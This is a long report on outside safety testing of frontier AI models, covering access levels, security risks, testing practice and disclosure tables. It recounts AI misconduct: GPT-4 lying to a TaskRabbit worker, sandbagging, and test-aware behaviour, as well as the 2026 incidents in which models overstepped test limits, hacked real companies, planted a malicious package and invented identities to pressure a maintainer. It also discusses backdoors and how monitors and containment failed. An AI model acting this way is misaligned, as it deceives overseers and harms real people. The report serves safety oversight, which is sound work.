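# External Access to Frontier AI Models for Safety Testing: Current Practice and Legal Requirements

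## Who tests frontier models from outside, and why

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was a frontier model then but is far from one now. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier models as those that trail the best performance on broad benchmarks by no more than a year. Several laws instead use the amount of computation spent on training, with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

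Companies that build frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them for dangerous abilities and usually publish a summary at release in a document called a system card. They also let some outside organisations test the models, often before public release, on terms the companies largely set themselves.

Staff who test their own company's model may share the same blind spots, and they have a product to ship. Brundage and colleagues describe safety teams under pressure to narrow their checks or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that test or audit AI, so they have a stake in whether outside testing is seen as necessary, but the pattern is familiar from other industries. Drug companies, for instance, did not need approval to sell a new medicine until after one killed more than 100 people in 1937.

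Developers make a more modest case for outside testing. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes outsiders as confirming a company's results, trying different methods on the same question, or providing expertise the company lacks. It leaves the developer to decide when to bring them in and how thoroughly they test.

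### What a safety test looks like

Many tests measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse requests. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes one. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of biology experts a helpful-only model, which answers harmful requests instead of refusing them. The experts worked through their own biological scenarios from start to finish, then scored how much the model's guidance would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. Testers need a helpful-only model because a refusal doesn't show what the model knows. Such tests are still easy to get wrong. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a quiz about pathogens, which may measure knowledge of general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon.

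To test a model's safeguards, a tester takes a request that the model should refuse, such as help with a cyberattack, and tries rewordings and tricks until the model complies or the tester runs out of ideas. OpenAI has let some cybersecurity and biology testers try models both with and without the safeguards. The difference between the two results is a rough measure of how effective the safeguards are.

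Other tests check for misaligned behaviour, where the danger comes from the model's own conduct rather than from its user. One example is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms because it has detected a test. Testers can't distinguish this from a lack of ability by the answers alone, so OpenAI gave several organisations direct access to the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. Reading it may reveal that a poor score was deliberate. Some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an annual scientific review of the field.

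### Why the release date matters

Outsiders can wait for a model's launch and test the product that everyone else gets. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawbacks of this approach. Guardrails on the commercial version hide the upper limit of what the model can do, and usage caps may leave testers with too few answers for sound statistics. Worse, the findings arrive too late. If the model has a dangerous ability, the public already has access to it, and the company decided to release the model without knowing.

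Outside testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and retrain them and nobody can recall the copies. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it to be as harmful as possible to gauge the worst case. It then asked outside assessors to review the methods and results, since few organisations outside the big laboratories could have repeated the experiment. The assessors' comments led OpenAI to change its final procedure.

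The results of a pre-release test go out of date because companies keep adjusting the model and the software around it and connecting it to new tools. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want continuous monitoring alongside periodic deep checks. They also note that a company may use a dangerous system only in-house, which leaves outsiders no public product to test. Outside testers therefore need both early and later access, and a rule that secures one does not secure the other.

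### Four kinds of outsider

"Third-party testing" covers arrangements that have little in common. Two facts separate them: who chose the outsider, and to whom the outsider answers.

*Invited evaluators* are organisations that the developer picks, such as METR, which measures how well models work on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for scheming and deception. They sign a contract with the company, sometimes take its money, and depend on its goodwill for the next invitation, so even honest evaluators may have reason to be tactful. OpenAI also reviews and approves what its invited evaluators publish.

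A *government institute* answers to its government, even when it gets access to models through agreements with the companies. The two most relevant here are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Department of Commerce and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). A company cannot choose a more lenient institute. But governments have trouble hiring and keeping people with the necessary skills, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues would leave most of the work to private bodies under public supervision.

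The *compliance auditor* checks whether a company does what a law, or its own written safety policy, requires. This can mean reading records and interviewing staff without running the model. The auditor answers to whoever relies on the audit, typically a regulator, but the company often hires and pays the auditor. To show the danger, Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens in financial auditing when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

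People often confuse auditors with evaluators. METR had to clarify that it had never meant to claim it had audited anything. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes auditing from evaluation and excludes compliance checks from its report on outside assessment. Brundage and colleagues prefer to combine the two in what they call "frontier AI auditing", which uses deep access to non-public information to check a company's claims and evaluate its systems and practices. They say nobody yet does this in full. Readers therefore learn little from the word "audit" in a law or press release unless they also know whether the auditor examines the model itself.

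The last type of outside tester is the *uninvited researcher*, an academic or hobbyist who uses an ordinary account or a downloaded open-weight model. The company doesn't choose these researchers or approve their results, but it writes the terms of use and can close their accounts.

Most of the dispute over access is about how much of the model invited evaluators can see, for how many days, and what they may publish. Invited evaluators include those who now work inside the companies. Protection from lawsuits and bans matters most to uninvited researchers. Companies' agreements with the American and British governments cover government institutes but not private evaluators. In EU, US federal and US state legislation, each clause needs to be checked for which of the four groups it covers.

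### From GPT-4 to the Seoul commitments

The best-known early case is GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and engaged more than 50 of them. One participant was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluations team, ARC Evals, later became METR. ARC wanted to know whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. It wrapped GPT-4 in a simple program that let the model run code, reason step by step and delegate to copies of itself. ARC tested whether this program, running on a cloud server with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person and hiding traces on a server.

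In one famous episode, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it reasoned that it should hide the truth and make up an excuse. It replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker then supplied the answer. The episode is less impressive than it sounds, since, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes, ARC's fuller account shows that the experimenters gave the model a good deal of help.

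ARC found early versions of GPT-4 ineffective at replicating themselves. But it could not fine-tune them (train them further for the task), and it never had access to the version that OpenAI released. That version had a longer context window and was better at solving problems, and weakness in both areas had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that ARC would need to test the final version, with its own fine-tuning, "before a reliable judgement" was possible. OpenAI had already launched the model by then. People now argue about the same issues in outside testing, namely which version testers get, how much access they have, and whether their results can affect the decision to release the model.

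In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and the number of signatories later reached 15, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), "drawing on independent domain experts". They also promised bounties or prizes for outsiders who report flaws. The promises about models applied only to those more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4. The companies did not specify who would do the checking or hold them accountable, a gap that PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* pointed out at once.

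In November 2023 political leaders and AI companies met at Bletchley Park in England, where Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced an agreement to test new models before release. Nobody published the agreement's terms, but in a chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments recognise their "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", both before and after deployment. Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute at the meeting. The UK government presented all this as a move away from companies alone judging the safety of their models. That was a fair description of the ambition, but no company took on a specific duty to hand anything over.

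The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced the most detailed promises, which 16 companies initially signed. They promised to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not release a model whose risks they could not bring below those thresholds. The commitments on outside testing are weaker. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as archived in the AGORA policy database, says risk assessments "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". The companies also agreed to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing the risks, so a company that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so.

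In 2024, critics on AI safety forums complained that companies were barely using external evaluators. From public information, they could at first find only one recent case of pre-release access, in which Google DeepMind gave the UK AI Safety Institute what they considered minimal access to a model. METR had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but had apparently had no special access since, although many people thought it had a standing arrangement. The critics had overlooked that Google also gave outside groups several weeks with a pre-release version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and let them turn its safety filters down or off.

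Critics also complained that companies cited red-teaming as if it were the same as evaluation. One critic roughly estimated that red-teaming might occupy a few experts for ten hours each, while a serious suite of tests takes 10,000 hours to develop. For the companies, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before deployment a nice idea but very hard to put into effect.

A dispute a year later showed how soft the Seoul wording was. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Google DeepMind told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI, but TIME's *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge* established that the institute received it only after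 the release. The delay arguably broke no commitment, because the company had promised to disclose whether outsiders took part in testing, but not to give them access.

Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators still had the same access as any ordinary user, while a select few got more access or got it earlier. This report examines what companies give those few today, and on what conditions. It also examines whether any rule in the European Union or the United States obliges a company to give an independent tester access to a model, or only to answer to a government and let an auditor inspect its files.

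## Levels of access and the security risk of each

OpenAI could truthfully say that an outsider had access to GPT-4 before launch, although ARC had only limited access to early versions. Another company could say the same if an evaluator had spent two months studying its model's internals. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies, evaluators and policymakers have no common way to describe this difference. In January 2026, they proposed dividing access into three dimensions: what a tester can do with the model, what the company tells the tester about it, and how much time the tester gets.

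### Model, information and time

Model access ranges from black-box to white-box. With black-box access, a tester can send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the tester can also see the model's internals, including its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and its gradients (how the output would shift after a slight change to the input or the model). The tester can also retrain the model towards any objective. Grey-box access falls in between, and typically lets the tester fine-tune the model on their own data or see the probability it gives to each possible next word.

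The relevant information covers the model's training data, the set-up in which it will run, the company's own test results and its safeguards. A company can share more or less of each. With its test results, for example, it might only confirm that an outsider's findings don't contradict them, describe its methods and sample sizes, or hand over full reports and transcripts. Small omissions can make an outsider's results misleading. An evaluator who hasn't seen the system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives the model) may conclude that the model can't do a task when those instructions require it to refuse.

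Charnock and colleagues think that one to three weeks is usually enough to find only the obvious problems. The evaluator can run existing tests and try some basic prompting, but can rarely design new tests or rerun ones that broke. An EU code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, whereas two outside evaluators got less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. But longer testing ties up the company's staff and may delay the release, and the model can change so much during testing that the results apply to a version nobody will use.

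A company can partly make up for limits on one of these dimensions by offering more on another. An evaluator with only a few days has little use for a thousand pages of documentation, but access to the model's word probabilities can save time by giving firmer statistics from fewer runs. However, some hidden flaws are very hard to find from outside, even for an evaluator who has the full training data.

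### The three Access Levels

Charnock and colleagues then bundle the dimensions into three Access Levels.

Access Level 1 (AL1) combines black-box access with minimal information and at least 20 business days. The tester gets the ordinary model, a helpful-only version, checkpoints from different points in training and the raw chain of thought, and can turn the safety filters on or off. The company also provides the system prompt, the dangerous topics that its training data covered or excluded, and a fairly detailed account of its safeguards. This lets an evaluator find obvious weaknesses and give basic assurance, which might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. Most outside evaluators still had much less than this at the end of 2025.

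AL2 adds fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, the probabilities it assigns to them, and information on how the safety filters respond to each prompt. The company also explains its own evaluation methods in detail. An evaluator can train the model towards a dangerous task to see how much hidden ability it has, or see how the filters respond to one jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards) and adjust the next. AL2 is meant for models with a significant jump in capability. Charnock and colleagues consider it "clearly within reach" for the companies, which seems fair, since outsiders have already received most of these kinds of access from one company or another.

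AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information and more than 20 business days. The evaluator can inspect activations and gradients, retrain the model with a custom objective and test the safety filters separately from the model. The company hands over a detailed breakdown of its training data, full reports and transcripts of its internal tests, and its rules on which employees can use the model. AL3 would probably give the most accurate results, and it suits cases where the release decision depends on them. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model at the time they wrote. The evidence that it works better comes from open-weight models.

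### What each rung of model access is for

The levels lump together several kinds of model access that testers need for different questions.

An ordinary account is the right way to test what a member of the public can get from the product today, with every filter and usage limit in place. But a tester can learn little from it about why a request failed, because companies usually add classifiers, automatic filters that scan prompts and answers and block the dangerous ones. A tester has to switch these off to learn whether the model itself would refuse if someone found a way around them.

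With its classifiers off, a model may still refuse most dangerous requests because it has been trained to. To learn how much it could help a criminal who had also broken through that training, the tester needs the helpful-only version. People who talk about testing "without safeguards" often don't distinguish between these two levels of access.

Evaluators use the raw chain of thought to detect sandbagging. Companies often show ordinary users only a summary, which may omit the sentence that reveals the model is deliberately underperforming.

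Fine-tuning matters because some abilities don't appear in response to prompts, however clever. It lets testers estimate what a model could do if someone with money and data trained it for a task. This matters in practice wherever customers can fine-tune a model themselves, as they can with some closed models and all open-weight ones.

Word probabilities help with rare behaviour. Suppose that a model gives a particular dangerous reply once in 50,000 attempts. A tester who sees only outputs would need about 150,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. A tester with the probabilities can calculate the figure directly, because the log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, each taken given the prompt and the words before it:

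log P(reply) = Σ log P(word *i* | prompt, words before *i*)

This works for one exact wording. The chance of any reply with the same meaning still takes some sampling to estimate.

Access to activations lets a tester check whether a model represents something internally that it doesn't write down, such as the fact that it is being tested. Gradients and unrestricted retraining give deeper access and are most useful against backdoors, which are hidden triggers, such as an odd phrase, that make an otherwise well-behaved model misbehave. A tester is very unlikely to guess the trigger by trial and error, but can use gradients to search for it more systematically.

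None of this requires the evaluator to take away a copy of the weights. The company can keep the weights on its own servers and let the evaluator run certain operations through a programming interface (API), or it can invite the evaluator on site. Having a copy matters mainly for assessing what a thief could do with the weights, using any method and with no time limit.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An evaluator with access only to the public versions of two models, A and B, gives both the same 200 dangerous tasks. For each model, the safeguards block 184 tasks, and the model attempts the other 16 and completes 6, or 3% of the total. The evaluator reports that neither model poses much danger.

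The companies then provide helpful-only versions with the filters off.

| Tasks completed out of 200 (invented figures) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Public version | 6 | 6 |
| Helpful-only version, filters off | 130 | 10 |

Model A turns out to be very capable and well guarded, while model B is just weak. The first test could not have told them apart. Running 2,000 tasks would only have made the 3% estimate more precise, and that figure does not measure capability. Counting only the attempted tasks gives 6 out of 16, or 38%, which is far too low for A and far too high for B, because the tasks that get past safeguards are not a random sample and are probably milder than the rest.

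The difference matters once someone discovers a jailbreak. If it works on half of the tasks that the safeguards blocked, A completes 68 tasks and B completes 8. The safeguards had been the public's only protection from A, and nothing in the evaluator's report indicated this.

An evaluator with only the helpful-only version would instead overestimate what people can do with A today. With both versions, the evaluator can calculate that the safeguards stop 124 of the 130 tasks that A could otherwise complete, or about 95%. Charnock and colleagues note that developers sometimes report only the results with safeguards on, so readers of a system card can underestimate what the model could do without them.

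### The argument for looking inside

The main academic argument for white-box access comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, published by Stephen Casper and colleagues in 2024. They pointed out that testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and choose them based on their own assumptions about what might go wrong. Testers who don't know how a model works may also misjudge why it gave a particular answer. Black-box methods already had a poor record of finding jailbreaks and backdoors. Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to see the model's internals and documents on how the developer built it, and suggested using APIs and on-site visits to address the security objection. The 2026 taxonomy, which Casper co-authored, takes its black-, grey- and white-box categories from the 2024 paper.

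In 2024 the main complaint about black-box tests was that they miss things. By 2026 a more serious concern was that a model may behave differently because it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, centres its argument about loss of control on this problem. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Tests for it look for deception and similar conduct, so if a model can recognise the test and behave well until it ends, a clean result is weak evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere.

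There is decent evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages in which the model speculated that it was in a test raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Models also seem to recognise tests without mentioning them in their written reasoning. Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from general release because of its hacking abilities, and found unspoken awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% in the written reasoning.

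Apollo Research concludes that evaluators need at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, model versions with reduced safeguards, and activations. If a company can suppress a model's internal representation of being tested, as Anthropic has done, outside evaluators should get an equivalent tool. More broadly, they should have whatever access the company's own testers relied on, unless the company can show they don't need it.

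Apollo Research earns its money from evaluations of this kind, so it would benefit from the rule it proposes. It is also asking for a lot, because activations appear only in AL3, which Charnock and colleagues had described four months earlier as going beyond the state of the art. The o3 experiment, the best evidence that awareness changes behaviour, required the ability to edit a model's reasoning and let it continue, but did not use activations. Ordinary customers lack this ability, but it reveals much less about how the model works than activations do, so a company nervous about white-box access could start by offering it.

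### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Companies have some reason to worry about giving outsiders access. A helpful-only model would be useful to a criminal, and researchers have shown that parts of a model's architecture can be inferred from its word probabilities. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

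*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, tries to identify these dangers. It draws on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, government, civil society and the cybersecurity industry. Most of the work took place in three online workshops between October and December 2025. Participants helped draw up the list of risks and countermeasures, commented on drafts between sessions and reviewed the paper in early 2026. Google supported the project. The paper covers private testers of closed models and leaves out government testing and open-weight models.

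The Access–Risk Matrix from Hurel and colleagues pairs eight kinds of access with seven security risks and one outcome, "weaponisation", which means using the model to cause real harm. A high rating means the attack would be much harder without that kind of access, and a medium rating means the access helps but is not the main route. The table below regroups these ratings and omits the low ones.

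| Kind of access | High risk | Medium risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Bypassing safeguards | Model theft, weaponisation, stolen credentials, access that outlasts its purpose |
| Reading the internals | Model theft, accidental exposure | Reconstructing the model, bypassing safeguards, weaponisation, stolen credentials |
| Changing the internals | Tampering, bypassing safeguards, weaponisation, access that outlasts its purpose | Model theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials |
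| Configuration, such as system prompts | None | Bypassing safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, access that outlasts its purpose |
| Training data | Reconstructing the model, accidental exposure | Tampering, weaponisation, stolen credentials |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Reconstructing the model, bypassing safeguards, stolen credentials |
| Tools and connections around the model | Access that outlasts its purpose | Bypassing safeguards |
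| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, access that outlasts its purpose | Model theft, tampering, weaponisation, accidental exposure |

The ability to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access, because a saboteur could plant a backdoor that affects everyone who later uses the model. The risk is smaller for fine-tuning, since the company can give the evaluator an isolated copy and delete it afterwards. Access to prompts and outputs is among the safer kinds, but someone with enough queries can train an imitation of the model on its answers, which OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done. Paying customers have the same opportunity, so giving this access to a handful of evaluators adds little risk.

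The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and many of the paper's examples do not involve evaluators. Their paper also illustrates the confusion they want to end. They adopt the three Access Levels but place the raw chain of thought and system prompts in AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues put both in AL1.

The more mundane risks on the list have the best evidence. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that spring. In March, an attacker found an AI-written app that a METR researcher had put on a personal cloud server, where a bug had silently disabled the login. The attacker got an AI agent on the server to reveal its access key and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR runs such large tests that nobody noticed the extra traffic for some time. The key worked only for public models. In May, while another group of attackers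 was probing METR's systems, a flaw in a public website made some unpublished data accessible. The database should have held nothing sensitive, but it included some outputs from non-public models or hidden chains of thought. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR believes the attackers never found it.

Access can also leak through other suppliers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that members of a private online forum had been using the restricted Mythos model since the day Anthropic announced it. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was investigating access through a vendor's systems.

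Most of the countermeasures that Hurel and colleagues propose are standard in cybersecurity. Evaluators would log in with hardware keys, and their credentials would expire automatically. Anyone working with weights would use a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that doesn't allow exports. Companies would log sessions and vet the evaluator's staff. Contracts would require evaluators to destroy data afterwards, report breaches, and tell the developer about any dangerous capability within a set number of hours. In return, evaluators would get legal protection for good-faith research. The developer is responsible for all the technical measures and shares responsibility for nearly all the others with the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues say that privacy-preserving tools need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for very large models.

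Misbehaviour by the model itself is a further danger. In the RUSI paper, Hurel and colleagues define it and distinguish it from attacks and accidents caused by people, but they say little more about it and focus on the attacks and accidents. Two months after publication, misbehaving models were the main news about outside testing.

### The incidents of summer 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of those runs, which made up three incidents, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

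All three incidents happened in test environments that belonged to Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking abilities for several developers. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises that required them to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the models had internet access, although they were told in their instructions that they did not. Neither company was monitoring the runs closely enough to notice.

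In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the target as real. The two victims that Anthropic was initially able to reach had not noticed anything.

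Irregular blamed "human oversight" for the clash of names, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. Semafor reported that models from OpenAI and Meta had also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests.

In the British case, the internet access was deliberate. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, says the institute wanted to see what models could do under the conditions a real attacker would have, so it let them go online and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. They reviewed the exercise's 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

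In the worst sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but admitted that several cases came close and that harm was avoided through human vigilance. The agents used the internet connection AISI had given them and did not break out of the part of the test environment that protected AISI's systems. Errors in some prompts had made the task look impossible by legitimate means, and no monitor was watching the runs live. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

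Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and had resumed them under new conditions by the end of August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes these conditions. Tests run without internet access by default, and the evaluator verifies this before each one. The evaluator also checks beforehand that the exercise can be solved, and has the model try to break out of the test environment under close supervision. Prompts state boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, which may be wrong. A live monitor ends any run that goes out of bounds. UK AISI promised finer network controls and live monitoring for its own tests.

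In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, and withdrew part of its explanation of the first three. In July it had described those three as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It then re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with altered evidence. When the evidence that the systems were real was made clearer, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the models' behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as to the open connection. It has also agreed to an independent inquiry by METR.

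### Too much access, or too little containment?

The dangerous access in these exercises was the models' access to the internet, which let them do real damage while outside testers were running them. The testers didn't need fine-tuning, activations or weights. They prompted models that had their cyber filters switched off, which even AL1 allows, so refusing evaluators white-box access would not have prevented the damage.

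The incidents are evidence against one level of access, testing with the filters off. Anthropic found that the classifiers on one of its public models would have blocked the three main incidents, so testing without filters carries a risk that testing the public product does not. But the worked example shows that without this access, evaluators could not tell a weak model from a strong one behind good filters, and would know least about the models that most need testing.

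Moving the tests back inside the companies wouldn't remove the risk either. Anthropic also found badly configured environments in its internal evaluations, and models had used them, though without compromising any outside systems. A more specific problem with outside testers is that developers depend on so few of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* calls it a problem in the evaluation supply chain, which seems right for the Irregular cases, where mistakes at one supplier affected three developers, but doesn't explain the British case.

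The better lesson is to improve containment, but that may not be enough for long. OpenAI's models escaped a sealed environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, and CyberScoop quotes Irregular itself as doubting that existing safeguards will hold as models get stronger.

The September reversal supports deeper access, at least for investigators. The July account relied on the chain of thought, and an outside evaluator with nothing else might well have reached the same wrong conclusion. One of Anthropic's automated monitors did, concluding from Mythos 5's written reasoning that the targets were simulated. Re-running the model from edited transcripts led to the revised account. The activations provided only weak evidence, which is a reason to be somewhat cautious about Apollo Research's hopes for them.

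Containment also makes tests less realistic. Real attackers use the internet, and Irregular argued that controlled access to it is sometimes critical for a realistic evaluation. According to Semafor, Irregular has nevertheless cut off all internet access for the models it tests. Anthropic says it will consider exceptions for its unreleased models with the evaluator, depending on whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. An evaluator that wants to test a model under an attacker's conditions now also needs the developer's agreement to do so.

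## Testing before a release: who is let in, for how long and what they find

### How a round of testing runs

A round of outside testing lasts from a few days to several weeks and usually finishes shortly before launch. For GPT-5, METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, six days before release. The blogger miclchen collected these and other published dates in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with the help of an AI model, quoting the original system cards and reports.

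The company starts the process by deciding which risks need an outside opinion, choosing an organisation for each and having it sign a non-disclosure agreement. Some outsiders run their own tests for OpenAI, while others review its methods or try the model on tasks from their field, as the biologists did with GPT-5. An organisation can decline. METR, for example, did not test GPT-5.5 directly because it was short of capacity and already busy with a longer assessment of OpenAI, according to OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

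The tester then gets access to one or more checkpoints through the company's API, usually with some background material. Often the company is still working on the model or its safeguards at this point. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR got the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual guardrails) and the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also sent a set-up guide for its coding agent, Codex, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

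Testers run their own tasks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all told the Future of Life Institute that testers could send more queries than paying customers, but not an unlimited number. Google DeepMind says it keeps no record of what testers ask the model, and OpenAI offers the same on request where it is technically feasible. Keeping no record protects the testers' methods and should also keep their questions out of the next model's training data, where they would spoil the test.

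After receiving the findings, the company may change the model or its safeguards and send a new checkpoint. OpenAI then shows testers any summary it plans to publish so that they can correct mistakes, but both OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the final say on what goes into their own system cards. The published results vary a lot in length. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes well over a page in METR's own words, whereas Google DeepMind publishes only its own high-level summary of what outsiders found.

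### Which companies let testers in

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine AI companies up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered its survey. The institute had only public documents for the other four. The table shows what it found for each company's flagship model at the time.

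| Company and model | Outside testers | Deepest access reported | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Unreleased checkpoint with full chain of thought | Company's summary; testers may publish after company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | CAISI, UK AISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and others | Helpful-only model; chain of thought for those who need it | Excerpts and summaries; testers may publish after company review |
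| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Model with safety filters off | Company's summary |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and four others | Helpful-only model | Summary of some findings; publication terms undisclosed |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Nothing |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None, according to the company | None | Nothing |
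| DeepSeek, V4 | No public mention | Undisclosed | Nothing |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | No public mention | Undisclosed | Nothing |
| Mistral, Large 3 | No public mention | Undisclosed | Nothing |

The main divide is between the four companies at the top, which all name their testers, and the rest. The rest include xAI, which is American, and Mistral, which is French, so the divide isn't simply between America and China. It can also change. In the Future of Life Institute's previous survey, from late 2025, xAI reported the longest outside testing of any company, more than five weeks on Grok-4 using a helpful-only version. But xAI didn't name the testers, so nobody can check the claim.

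Z.ai had also reported outside testing in that earlier survey. It said the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the country's industry ministry, had examined GLM-4.6 for "general safety issues". On paper, the terms were freer than any American company's. The academy had a helpful-only model and unlimited queries, and it could publish without Z.ai's approval. For GLM-5, Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside tests.

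Even the top four leave gaps in what they disclose. Anthropic didn't say how long its testers had with Opus 4.7 or whether they had financial ties to the company, and Meta didn't disclose either point. The institute also looked for evidence that an independent expert had verified that each company ran its own dangerous-capability tests properly and reported them accurately. It found no mention of such a check for any of the nine flagship models.

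The row for Anthropic understates the scope of its testing. METR also tested Mythos 5, and Anthropic reported that METR's results agreed with its own view of how well the model could do AI research. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic published results from UK AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. Still, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself.

Companies can also start using a model internally before outsiders have finished their pre-release tests. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing of GPT-5.5 finished only after the company had deployed it widely among its own staff. Meta said that its outside tests came first. The order matters more as models get better at hacking and at working alone, because such a model could do damage from inside the company before testing is finished.

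### How many days testers get

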